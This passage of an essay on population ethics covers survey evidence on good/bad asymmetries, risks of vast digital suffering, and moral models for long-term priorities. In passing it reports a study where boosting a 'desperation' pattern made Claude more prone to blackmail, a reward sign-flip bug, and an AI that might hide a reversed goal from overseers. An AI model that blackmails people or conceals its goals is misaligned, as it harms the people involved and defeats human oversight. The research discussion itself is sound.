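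MacAskill has cited the symmetrical ratings when discussing whether it is good to create happy people. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that significant asymmetries also have popular support. Both findings are real, but the symmetrical ratings don't establish an exchange rate of 1. A rating of "better" or "worse" has no fixed unit, so someone could choose equally strong words for both changes and still want several happy lives to make up for one miserable life.

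### Larger and smaller civilisations

Study 3a is the most relevant to ceilings on goodness, because it varied scale. Participants compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times as large as the other. Some of the 789 participants compared civilisations in which everyone was happy, and the others compared ones in which everyone was unhappy. The civilisations had several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation or shortages. All participants then compared civilisations whose members had neutral lives. They rated their preferences from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

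| Population sizes | Happy | Unhappy | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 | 4.65 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 | 3.98 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 | 3.48 |

Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When the people were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller civilisation, and this preference grew stronger as the numbers rose. An earlier survey by Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, also found more agreement about bad lives. In it, 69 per cent of people thought a smaller population with bad lives was better than a larger one, while 46 per cent thought a larger population with excellent lives was better than a smaller one.

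If the strength of a preference reflects the difference in value, several rules fit these ratings poorly. On the linear view, the difference grows with each step down the table, so both preferences should get stronger. Averagism implies that size doesn't matter. The discount rule implies the same, at least for the unhappy civilisations, because it scores them all zero. If goodness has an upper limit and badness has a lower limit equally far from zero, both preferences should eventually weaken.

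A ceiling on goodness without a floor on badness fits better, but the ceiling would have to be very low. Suppose *n* happy people are worth *n*/(1,000 + *n*), which puts a thousand people at half the ceiling. Going from 1,000 people to 10,000 then adds 0.41, while going from one million to ten million adds only 0.0009. If it took a million people to reach half the ceiling, the preference for the larger civilisation should have been strongest in the middle row of the table rather than the top row. No ceiling of this kind can explain why participants preferred one billion happy people to ten billion, because the extra people would still add a little value.

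Worries about crowding may explain the reversal. Several participants mentioned them in their comments despite instructions to set aside overpopulation and similar problems, and Caviola and colleagues excluded 38 people who said afterwards that they had not done so. Ratings for the neutral civilisations also suggest a dislike of very large populations, because they fell from 4.65 to 3.48 even though the extra lives were neither good nor bad.

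We can roughly correct the other ratings by comparing them with the neutral ones. The ratings for happy civilisations are higher by 0.47, 0.35 and 0.23 as the populations grow, so the preference for more happy people fades but no longer reverses. The ratings for unhappy civilisations are lower by 1.61, 1.42 and 1.16, so the aversion to more unhappy people weakens slightly instead of growing. Unhappiness still moves the ratings three to five times as far as happiness does. But the growing aversion to large unhappy populations, which seemed to count against a floor, may be mostly an aversion to large populations of any kind.

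The Center for Reducing Suffering uses this experiment to argue that ordinary views imply we should prioritize preventing futures with many miserable beings. The corrected figures still support giving misery extra weight, but they give little support to the idea that this weight increases with scale.

Participants also stated their ideal population sizes. The median was 1.5 million for a happy civilisation and 100 for an unhappy one. If people had been thinking only about welfare, their ideal size for the unhappy civilisation should have been zero. They may have wanted humanity to exist even in misery, or they may have found it hard to take the question literally.

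### Adding sufferers to raise the average

In Study 3d, 482 people compared civilisations that differed in both average and total welfare. In one unhappy pair, the smaller civilisation had 1,000 people at −100, and the larger had the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90. The extra people raise average welfare from −100 to −95 but lower total welfare from −100,000 to −190,000. The larger civilisation is worse under plain subtraction, separate aggregation and minimalist views.

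On average, participants judged it better to add the extra people. On a scale from 1 (full agreement with the average) to 7 (full agreement with the total), they scored 3.3 when told to answer quickly and 3.65 when told to reflect. When the extra people were at −10, the scores were about 2.3 and 2.5, which shows an even clearer preference for adding them. Across all the unhappy pairs, the difference between quick and reflective answers was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

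When asked about the principle directly, the same participants said it would be bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if they were less unhappy than the current average. More than a third gave conflicting answers to the two questions. They may have compared the civilisations as wholes without noticing that one had all the people in the other plus a thousand more unhappy people. If so, their preference is weak evidence for averagism, because many of them rejected the view's implication once they saw it.

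In Study 3c, participants showed a similar concern with quality when comparing happy populations. They were roughly indifferent between 1,000 people at +100 and 100,000 people at +70, but they preferred the 1,000 to a billion people at +50, who have 500,000 times as much total welfare. This counts against valuing a population by multiplying its size by its average welfare, though a version of that product could still fit if additional people soon stopped adding value.

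In Study 3b, only 47 per cent of participants recognised that 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 people at +40 have the same total. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) concludes that ordinary people resist purely arithmetic approaches to welfare. Reinstein quotes the same evaluator's more basic doubt, that the answers might be random behaviour from people forced into a utilitarian framework. The answers are unlikely to be purely random, because the ratings changed systematically with population sizes and welfare levels, and the preference for a higher average remained when Caviola and colleagues excluded everyone who got the arithmetic wrong. But they could still come from a rule of thumb that people would not endorse.

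### When a mixture is worse than the sum of its parts

A cockroach ruins a good meal by briefly touching it, but no food can make a plate of cockroaches appetising by touching it. The psychologists Rozin and Royzman use this example in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001) to introduce a distinction between two ways in which bad things can outweigh good ones. Negative potency means that a bad thing has more effect than a good thing of the same objective size, as when losing $100 feels worse than winning $100 feels good. Negativity dominance means that a mixture seems worse than the sum of its parts, even after allowing for potency. For example, if losing $100 feels exactly as bad as winning $150 feels good, dominance means that doing both still feels bad.

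Plain subtraction with a high exchange rate can represent potency but not negativity dominance. If the goods in a world feel like +1,000 and the bads like −1,000, subtraction gives zero, but someone who shows negativity dominance would judge the world to be negative overall.

Rozin and Royzman had only limited evidence that people combine values in this way. They mention unpublished data in which people rated foods and sweaters touched by both a liked and a disliked person below the sum of their ratings for each person's touch alone. But when they asked people about losing and then gaining $100, most gave the obvious answer of zero.

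They also asked 14 college students to imagine a red button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, it would also give another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure, and in the other, it would give ten people a minute each. Nobody would press it. The smallest amount of pleasure that would change anyone's mind was 800 minutes in the first version, and in the second, all but one student said that no number of people would be enough. These answers seem to fit the view that good can't make up for extreme suffering, but pressing the button meant hurting someone, which the students may have refused to do for other reasons, and the sample was tiny. The experiment also doesn't test dominance, because a very high exchange rate would explain most of the answers.

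Even a clear case of dominance would not show that people multiply. Suppose they rate a meal at +4 and a piece of music at −4, and rate having both at −1. The music may have reduced the meal's value by a quarter, to +3, as a multiplicative discount would, or the contrast with the meal may have made the music seem a quarter worse, at −5.

To test whether people multiply, researchers would need to add the same suffering to worlds with different amounts of good. Suppose people value two worlds at 1,000 and 2,000, and then learn that each also contains the same ten lives of misery. If they subtract, both values should fall by the same amount, say 100, but if they multiply by 0.9, the values should fall by 100 and 200. Neither Rozin and Royzman nor Caviola and colleagues made this comparison. The questions about percentages can't replace it, because they only locate the point where a world stops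 being bad, and two rules can share that point while giving different values everywhere else.

### Recent surveys of life satisfaction

Two British surveys from 2025 studied the related question of how much improvements matter for people at different levels of wellbeing. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) gave 300 people choices between a guaranteed life situation and a gamble on a better or worse one, with death among the possible outcomes. Most were averse to risk, and they were more averse to inequality across society than to risk in their own lives, regardless of their political views.

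Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 people how important it was to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10. With the importance of going from 2 to 3 set at 100, the median answer for going from 9 to 10 was 49. The answers roughly fit a rule that adds up the square roots of people's scores.

The results again depended on the method. In Layard and Oparina's survey, raising someone's satisfaction from 8 to 10 was worth more than half as much as raising it from 2 to 4. In their calculations from Cooper and colleagues' data, it was worth only about 2% to 13% as much. A fifth of the survey's respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and this group gave no extra weight to the least satisfied.

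Giving extra weight to people near the bottom is not the same as giving extra weight to suffering, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone can think it twice as important to help a person at 2 as a person at 9 and still believe that both have lives well worth living. Layard and Oparina's scale has no point below which a life is worse than nothing, and a square root has no meaning for negative scores. Cooper and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Mukuria and others that did include states worse than death. As health declined towards the point where living is no better than being dead, each further step down mattered more, but below that point each further step mattered less. This is weak evidence that there is a limit to how bad a single life can be, but it isn't evidence about whether total badness levels off as more people suffer.

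### From people's judgments to value

Layard and Oparina say that there is no scientific answer to how much weight the worst-off should get, and that public opinion matters because governments have to decide. This is a good reason to study what people think, but it doesn't make the majority right about which futures are best. The averages also hide disagreement. The second evaluator for the Unjournal objects that the average of different moral positions may be nobody's position. In Study 1c, the average answer was 62 per cent, but the most common answer was 51.

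Survey results can still affect a philosophical argument that assumes nearly everyone shares some intuition. Philosophers often treat it as intuitive that creating a happy person is neutral, but Caviola and colleagues' participants generally thought it was good, so defenders of neutrality can't rely on the view being widely shared. The experiments could also show which intuitions deserve less trust because they come from misreading a question or from a general aversion to large numbers.

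Treating an exchange rate from a survey as a fact about value is much riskier. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry from Caviola and colleagues' experiments to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report, and concludes that the world's total is negative. Contestabile (2022), last updated in 2026, develops the argument at greater length and acknowledges that such surveys find more happy than suffering people. The result depends on the exchange rate we choose. If 80 per cent of people are happy, 20 per cent are unhappy and all feel equally strongly, the balance per person is 0.5 at an exchange rate of 1.5, 0.2 at 3, and −0.9 at 8.5.

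## How a flourishing future with advanced AI could contain vast suffering

Whatever exchange rate we choose, the value of a future also depends on how much suffering it contains. The ten units in the running example are arbitrary. A civilisation with advanced AI might use a far smaller share of its resources in ways that cause suffering, but it could be so large that even a tiny share would cause more suffering than there has been in the Earth's history.

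Researchers call the possibility of suffering on that scale an s-risk, short for suffering risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argued in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, should consider s-risks as well as extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses a stricter standard, under which the suffering must be significant relative to the scale of the whole long-term future. A future could therefore contain more suffering than the Earth ever has and still not meet that standard.

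### A tiny share of a vast population

To compare past and future suffering, we have to guess at both. These guesses make the past deliberately grim:

1. About 100 billion humans have lived so far, and each spent ten years in severe suffering.
2. For the past 500 million years, 10¹⁹ animals, most of them insects, have been alive at any one time. All of them suffered constantly, but a year of an animal's suffering counts a thousandth as much as a year of a human's.
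3. In the future, 10²⁸ people will live for 100 years each. This is the estimate that Mogensen cites, and many of these people could be digital.
4. A small share of them suffer severely all their lives, and everyone else flourishes.

Humans have then suffered for 10¹² years in total, and animals for the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁴ human years. The future will contain 10³⁰ years of life. If one future person in 10¹⁸ suffers, future suffering will equal all human suffering so far. One person in 200,000 would have to suffer for it to equal the animals' suffering as well.

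The answer depends heavily on how much animal suffering counts and how many people will ever live. If a year of an animal's suffering counted as much as a year of a human's, one in 200 people would have to suffer. If only 10²³ people will ever live, half of them would have to suffer.

If one person in 200,000 suffers, the other 99.9995 per cent can still flourish. When suffering is simply subtracted at an exchange rate of 1, this future has 99.999 per cent of its achievable value, and it remains better than extinction until the rate reaches about 200,000. The loss can be far greater if goods and bads have separate ceilings. On Forethought's assumptions, bads amounting to one part in 10²² would then halve the future's value.

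### Minds that people own and copy

Most of the sufferers might be digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025. Their median forecast was that companies would produce 65 per cent of the digital minds that exist ten years after the first one. A company could own such a mind, copy it like any other program and run it for as long as that was profitable.

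The owners might not know that they had created anything that could suffer. When Caviola and Saad asked participants what proportion of digital minds people would create on purpose, the median answer was 37 per cent, but one large group expected almost none and another expected most or all. They also thought that the public would underestimate how much welfare these minds could have.

Forethought points out that people who suffered discrimination won better treatment partly by protesting and organising, but the 200 million chickens that humans slaughter each day can't do this. Designers could make digital minds that never complain. Some might enjoy their work, though Forethought suggests their servitude could still be bad. Others might be miserable and unable to tell anyone.

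Suffering could also be a by-product of making a mind or of studying one. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants thought that training might involve intense pain because it relies on strong signals of reward and punishment. The median participant expected only 10 per cent of digital minds' welfare to occur before deployment, since a company can train a system once and then run many copies. A scientist might test a treatment for depression on a simulated patient, or an AI might simulate people to predict what they will do. If the simulation is detailed enough for the simulated person to feel anything, running one bad day a million times would create about 2,700 years of suffering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime".

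All of this could happen even if AI did what people asked. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* distinguishes AI that people misuse, AI with the wrong goals, and AI that faithfully follows values that give little weight to suffering. It argues that the third has received too little attention. For example, an AI that served today's consumers perfectly would presumably keep producing cheap meat.

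### What optimisation does to a bad that nobody has priced

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers an early mathematical model of why something bad might grow, rather than stay the same, when an AI's objective ignores it. In the model, a robot acts on behalf of a human who cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum, and resources are limited, so raising one attribute uses resources and lowering one frees them.

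If an attribute that the objective leaves out is still above its minimum, the robot can raise its score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes. The robot can reach a stable state only when no such trade remains, which means that every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four scores, for advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, so the sum is highest, at 20, when each score is 5. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, and no score can be negative, those two rise to about 7.1 each while diversity and well-being fall to zero. The sum is then about 14, so the designers lose nearly a third of the value, but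 the outcome is still good.

The loss can be much worse if welfare can fall below zero. For example, a company might run digital workers and measure only their output, which is 100 when their welfare is zero. Each unit of welfare it takes away frees enough resources to produce another tenth of a unit of output.

| Lowest possible welfare | Output | Output plus welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
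| −10 | 101 | 91 |
| −100 | 110 | 10 |
| −1,000 | 200 | −800 |

In the last row, doubling the company's output has multiplied misery by ten. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result. It holds for any level of value, however low, provided that the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. If the minimum for any one unmentioned attribute is low enough, the robot will eventually bring the total value down to that level or below.

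The model assumes that lowering welfare always frees resources, even below zero. This is true of many farms, where crowding animals together costs less than giving them space, even though farmers don't want them to suffer. But a company that gets nothing from a digital mind can save more by switching it off than by making it miserable, which leaves welfare at zero. An AI that killed everyone to use the Earth's materials would also leave welfare at zero. So optimisation risks creating vast suffering mainly where minds are useful and cost less to run when they are unhappy than when they are content. Nobody knows whether that will be true of digital minds.

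Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that the human can do better by updating the robot's objective at regular intervals. But if nobody knows that the digital workers can suffer, nobody will add their welfare to the objective.

### Threats that somebody carries out

In a conflict, one side may cause suffering because the other side wants to prevent it. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. Alice commits to mistreating vast numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, Alice spends those resources on things he doesn't value.

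Suppose a group within the civilisation of 1,010 units threatens to spend 100 of them on suffering, and there is a one in ten chance that it will do so. Otherwise, all 1,010 units produce goods. The expected amount of bad is 10 units, as in the running example, and plain subtraction gives the same expected value, 990. If goods have a ceiling of 1 but every unit of bad counts −1, the expected value is also unchanged, at about −9. With mirror-image curves, however, the expected value is 0.90 under the threat, compared with 0.09 when ten units of suffering are certain. The floor makes 100 units of suffering scarcely worse than ten, so a one in ten chance of 100 units seems much less serious than the certainty of ten.

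Forethought concludes that even a small fraction of resources spent on threats could destroy most of the future's value if bads weigh more than goods, if there is a limit to how good things can get but no real limit to how bad, or if bads take far fewer resources to produce than goods. It adds that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. There is little public research on how likely any of this is, partly because spreading the idea can make threats more likely.

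### Nearly right values

An essay on Reducing Suffering, the website of the researcher Brian Tomasik, describes how an attempt to do good could have terrible results. It uses the term "near miss" for an AI whose values are almost, but not quite, what its designers intended. In one example, an AI has a perfect description of human values, but a single sign error makes it minimise them, and it fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. In a less extreme example, people ask an AI to create as many happy beings as possible, but it slightly misunderstands happiness and creates beings with severe depression or anxiety. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to do either of these things.

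Tomasik considers an AI that is meant to reduce suffering but, because of a sign error, increases it instead. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that could be created. An AI that works as intended could prevent at most that millionth, while one with the sign reversed would create nearly all the rest. If the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million, giving the AI a concern for suffering increases expected suffering.

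He calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether its conclusion is right. He also doubts that near misses are the worst case overall, because an AI with slightly distorted human values might still avoid the worst kinds of pain. An AI that maximized only paperclips would simulate people in agony if this helped it with some task.

A sign error of this kind has occurred in practice. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an experiment in which people rated text and a language model learned to write what they preferred. A change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed a penalty for straying too far from ordinary language, so the model learned to write fluent text that raters would score as low as possible. OpenAI had told the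 raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon produced nothing else.

People debated how much to worry about this in an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. (A hyperexistential catastrophe is one worse than extinction.) One commenter argued that developers would notice such a fault and turn the system off, as OpenAI had. This commenter gave an AI that starts with no knowledge and trains on the reversed goal under a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone before anybody noticed. Another objected that reversing an AI's goal would produce the worst outcome for humans only if everything else about the AI were almost perfect. If its picture of human values were inaccurate, it might use people as raw material instead.

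One reply was that the mistake had already happened at a major company, and that greater care might make it only about ten times less likely. The commenter who expected developers to notice also accepted that a sign error would be more dangerous in an AI that was already highly capable when it received its goal, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. OpenAI's model was a modest example of such a system, because it had learned to write before the experiment began, which helps explain its fluency. Anyone who read its output could see that it was wrong, but a reversed goal would be much harder to catch in an AI that could hide what it was doing.

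### The price of pain and pleasure

Both a threat and a reversed goal would involve creating suffering on purpose, so the damage depends on how much suffering a given amount of resources can produce. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, compares computer hardware designed to maximize pleasure with hardware designed to maximize pain. By symmetry, he expects the first to produce as much pleasure per joule as the second produces pain. If so, only a moral reason could justify using an exchange rate other than 1 for such hardware.

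Knutsson objects that nobody has defined units of pleasure and pain. We can't say whether fear takes more energy than pride without knowing what one unit of each would be, and he thinks the same is true of pleasure and pain. He adds that Shulman's claim leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware. Hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to make than hardware for pleasure, even if both ran equally efficiently.

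The Center for Reducing Suffering also cites some Epicurean views on which the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure, so nothing positive can match the worst agony. No one has tested any of these claims on optimised hardware, because none exists. The dispute also matters little for suffering that is only a by-product, since its amount depends on the task the minds are doing.

### Forecasts and experiments

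Nobody has yet identified a digital mind that suffers, so the case for expecting vast digital suffering rests mainly on argument. The data come from the history of animal farming, small accidents such as OpenAI's, surveys of experts, and experiments on language models that may not feel anything.

Caviola and Saad's participants gave a median probability of 90 per cent that digital minds are possible in principle. Their median probability that someone will create one was 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040, they expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of its creation. The researchers caution that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

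Participants also rated the overall welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5, and 20 per cent of those who answered expected a negative balance. A positive balance could still include a great deal of suffering. If digital minds equivalent to a billion humans existed and 1 per cent of them were wretched, the balance could be very good, but there would be as much misery as in ten million wretched people.

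*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three studies that looked for signs of pleasure and pain inside current AI systems. In one, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found patterns of activity in their model Claude that correspond to 171 emotions. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation, Claude became more likely to resort to blackmail. But Claude used the same patterns for its own character as for characters in stories, which suggests that they may represent the idea of an emotion rather than an emotion Claude has.

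In another study, researchers showed models pairs of conversations as if the models had taken part in them, and asked which had made them happier. The answers were fairly consistent, more so in larger models, and agreed moderately well with separate ratings of each conversation (average correlation 0.47). In the remaining study, researchers used rewards and penalties to train a small model to find its way through a maze, and examined how its internal representations changed.

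Williams concludes that these experiments can't distinguish something that works like pleasure or pain from preferences, judgments of value or role-play. Even a state that worked exactly like pain might not be conscious. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) traces how a language model makes choices involving pain and pleasure. It likewise says that learned associations between words could explain such behaviour without consciousness.

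Other people have used similar methods for less scientific ends. According to SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026), a project called the AI Torture Chamber attracted wide attention in September 2026. It pushed a small model running on a laptop towards a pattern associated with pain, and the model wrote that it felt like it was drowning. Because the pattern was meant to produce such text, the words are very weak evidence that the model felt anything. But if such models could suffer, anyone with a laptop could torment them.

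Company policy has begun to address the possibility. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, but Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, quotes an exemption for testing and research. The rules therefore target gratuitous cruelty by users and do little about suffering that might arise from training, research or ordinary work.

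Other people in the field think such policies are a mistake. Suleyman (2026), the head of Microsoft's AI division, says in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that AIs do not feel or suffer, and that developers must not train them to act as though they do. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) consider it unlikely that current neural networks are conscious, but they do not rule out artificial consciousness. If Suleyman is right and this remains true of future AIs, there will be no digital suffering, however many systems people build. If he is wrong, training AIs not to express distress would remove one of the few signs that they were suffering.

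### Why the future might contain little suffering

Few people want suffering for its own sake, and a civilisation with advanced technology may rarely need it. Caviola and Saad's participants suggested that happy digital minds might be more productive, more stable and easier to sell, and that they might be able to alter themselves to avoid bad experiences. Pain steers animals away from injury, but an artificial mind might get the same guidance from feeling slightly less pleasure. In Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik considers whether such "gradients of bliss" could work. He is unsure, and doubts that our successors would build minds like this out of altruism even if they could.

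Wealth should also make suffering easier to prevent. Forethought argues that even if most people care little about digital minds, a minority could pay the rest to treat them well. In the running example, doing the work of the last ten units without any suffering might cost half a unit of resources. A group with 1 per cent of the civilisation's resources would have about ten units, so it could pay the whole cost and keep 95 per cent of its resources. But a minority willing to pay to prevent suffering is also an ideal target for threats, which weakens the argument.

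AI systems themselves might help prevent such suffering. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested how five models treated other AIs. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely of the five to support an AI that expressed distress. It was also the most likely to add protections, such as a way to leave, when it designed experiments on other models. The researchers could not establish whether concern for the other AIs caused this behaviour.

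Richer societies have greatly reduced hunger, disease and untreated pain among humans. But factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, was slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year by 2025, according to Forethought. Many people in rich countries dislike how farms treat these animals but have not paid to end it. Digital minds might fare better because they could describe what was happening to them, if their designers had not trained them to keep quiet and people believed them.

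## How the choice of model changes priorities for the long-term future

People who want to improve the long-term future can try to make humanity's survival more likely, or they can try to make the future better if humanity survives. If extinction has a value of zero, the two efforts combine as a product:

Expected value = chance of survival × expected value given survival

The total here is the chance of survival multiplied by the expected value given survival, or expected quality. Expected quality can be negative, and a higher chance of survival then makes the total worse. The chance itself can't be negative, so two minus signs never cancel. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent. If expected quality is 0.1, raising the chance to 90 per cent raises the total from 0.08 to 0.09. If expected quality is −0.1, the same change lowers the total from −0.08 to −0.09. Raising expected quality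 by 0.05 while the chance stays at 80 per cent adds 0.04 in both cases.

MacAskill puts expected quality at 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible future's value, up from less than 1 per cent in his book *What We Owe the Future*. At 7.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent chance of survival, removing every risk of extinction would raise the future's expected value from 0.06 to 0.075, while doubling expected quality would raise it to 0.12. This comparison ignores how hard each would be to achieve and assumes that expected quality is positive. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one reader expected a neutral future instead, because people who can redesign themselves and their descendants may end up with very different values from ours.

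### How much good to require and how much to expect

Whether expected quality is positive depends on a moral judgment and a forecast. David Althaus, who also worked on the experiments about population ethics, gives each of them a number in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. The N-ratio, for "normative", is how many times as important it is to reduce bads as to increase goods. It is the exchange rate under another name. The E-ratio, for "expected", is the amount of good we expect for each unit of bad. If *b* is the expected amount of bad, plain subtraction gives

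V = (E − N) × b

The future therefore has a positive expected value only if E is greater than N. In the running example, E is 100, so survival is good for anyone whose N-ratio is below 100.

E is the expected total of good divided by the expected total of bad, not the average of the ratios in different futures. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 1,000 units of good and 1 of bad, and the other with 10 units of good and 100 of bad. The two ratios average about 500, but the expected totals are 505 units of good and 50.5 of bad, so E is 10. Someone with an N-ratio of 100 who used the average would think the future was very good, when its expected value is −4,545.

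To estimate N, Althaus suggests asking people to imagine a world where 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia, and to say how many people must live in the utopia before they would create this world. An answer of 10,000 implies an N-ratio of 100. But a person may not have a single ratio. Althaus imagines Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for one good hour. A survey could test whether people have a general ratio by checking whether those who give high answers to some dilemmas also give high answers to others.

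The E-ratio depends on what a person values. Althaus compares a utilitarian with an AI that wants paperclips and dislikes spam. Both might expect the future to contain 1,000 times as much pleasure as suffering, and ten times as many spam emails as paperclips. The utilitarian's E-ratio is then 1,000 and the AI's is one tenth, even though they expect the same future.

People who agree on a forecast and on what is good and bad can still draw opposite conclusions. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival. If it survives, there is a 95 per cent chance of the future in the running example and a 5 per cent chance of a dystopia with 100 units of good and 1,000 of bad. A donor can pay for one of two projects. The table shows how much each project changes expected value at N-ratios of 3 and 100, which are close to the answers people gave to different questions in experiments.

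| Project | N-ratio of 3 | N-ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the chance of survival from 80% to 85% | +39 | −250 |
| Cut the chance of dystopia, given survival, from 5% to 4% | +31 | +799 |

Survival is the better project at a ratio of 3 and does harm at a ratio of 100. Preventing the dystopia becomes the better choice once N passes about 3.7, well before the future's expected value turns negative at an N of about 16.

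### A safe option and an ambitious one

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safety-focused option, which makes common-sense utopia very likely, with an upside-focused option, which gives a high chance of a near-best future but also some chance of a terrible one. If we treat their "eutopia" as the best feasible future and their "dystopia" as the worst, we can evaluate both options with the illustrative scores from their table.

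| Outcome | Safety option | Upside option | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 5% | 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 90% | 0% | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 5% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | 0% | 10% | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Without limits on value, the safety option is worth 0.05 and the upside option is worth 0.6. Common-sense utopia adds almost nothing on this view, so the safety option's value comes almost entirely from its 5 per cent chance of the best future. With a ceiling and a floor, the safety option is worth 0.77 and the upside option is still worth 0.6. With only a ceiling, the safety option is still worth 0.77, but the upside option is worth 0.7 − 1,000, or about −999.

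On the two views with a ceiling, the safety option would be better even without the risk of dystopia. If extinction replaced the dystopia, the upside option would be worth 0.7 on both views, less than the safety option's 0.77. The risk does determine whether the upside option is better than extinction. On the view with only a ceiling, the chance of dystopia would have to be below 7 in 100,000 for that to be true.

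### Comparing stakes across moral views

Someone who is unsure which of these views is right needs a way to decide how much is at stake on each view before averaging their scores, because the scale of a value function is arbitrary. Suppose they give each view a third of their credence. If we multiply all of one view's scores by ten, it still ranks every gamble the same way, but it has ten times as much influence on the average.

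The table above sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view. We could instead assume that the gap between extinction and the worst future, or between the worst future and the best, is the same size on all three views. Another option, variance normalisation, rescales the views so that their scores all have the same standard deviation across the futures we think possible.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider comparing the views in pairs. Every extra bad counts in full on both the view with no limits and the view with only a ceiling, so the worst future is plausibly equally bad on both. The best future is plausibly equally good on the two views with a ceiling. Setting these values equal puts all three views on one scale, where the best future is worth 10,000 on the view with no limits and 1 on the other two.

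Applied to the same scores, these methods give the following averages. Only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

| What the views have in common | Safety option | Upside option |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap between worst and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Gap between worst and best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation, all four outcomes equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
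| Standard deviation, worst future 1% likely, others 33% each | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise agreement | 167 | 1,667 |

The favoured option changes between rows, even though the facts, the probabilities of each option and the credence in each view stay the same. Even variance normalisation can favour either option, depending on how likely we thought the worst future was before we considered the options. Using their own assumptions, Moorhouse and MacAskill find that it narrowly favours the safety option.

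They reject the methods that fix the gap between two outcomes, because these depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a view that sets no upper limit on value, that discovery makes the best feasible future over a billion times better. If we keep its score at 1, a project that helps a fixed number of people must count for less than a billionth as much as before. It would be absurd for a discovery about distant galaxies to take away nearly all of a moral view's influence on what we do on Earth.

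Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* shows that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory we take seriously. Following the theory we find most likely can do the same, though it might otherwise seem a good way to avoid comparing stakes.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, among options better than extinction, views that set no limits on value should probably have the most influence. One objection they mention is that, if we compare stakes across all the worlds we might have lived in, such a view has most at stake in worlds where far more value is possible than in ours, so perhaps it should have little influence here. Their comparison also omits minimalist views, on which even a perfect future is worth no more than extinction, so we can't use a scale that sets extinction at 0 and a perfect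 future at 1.

### Whether reducing extinction risk is good

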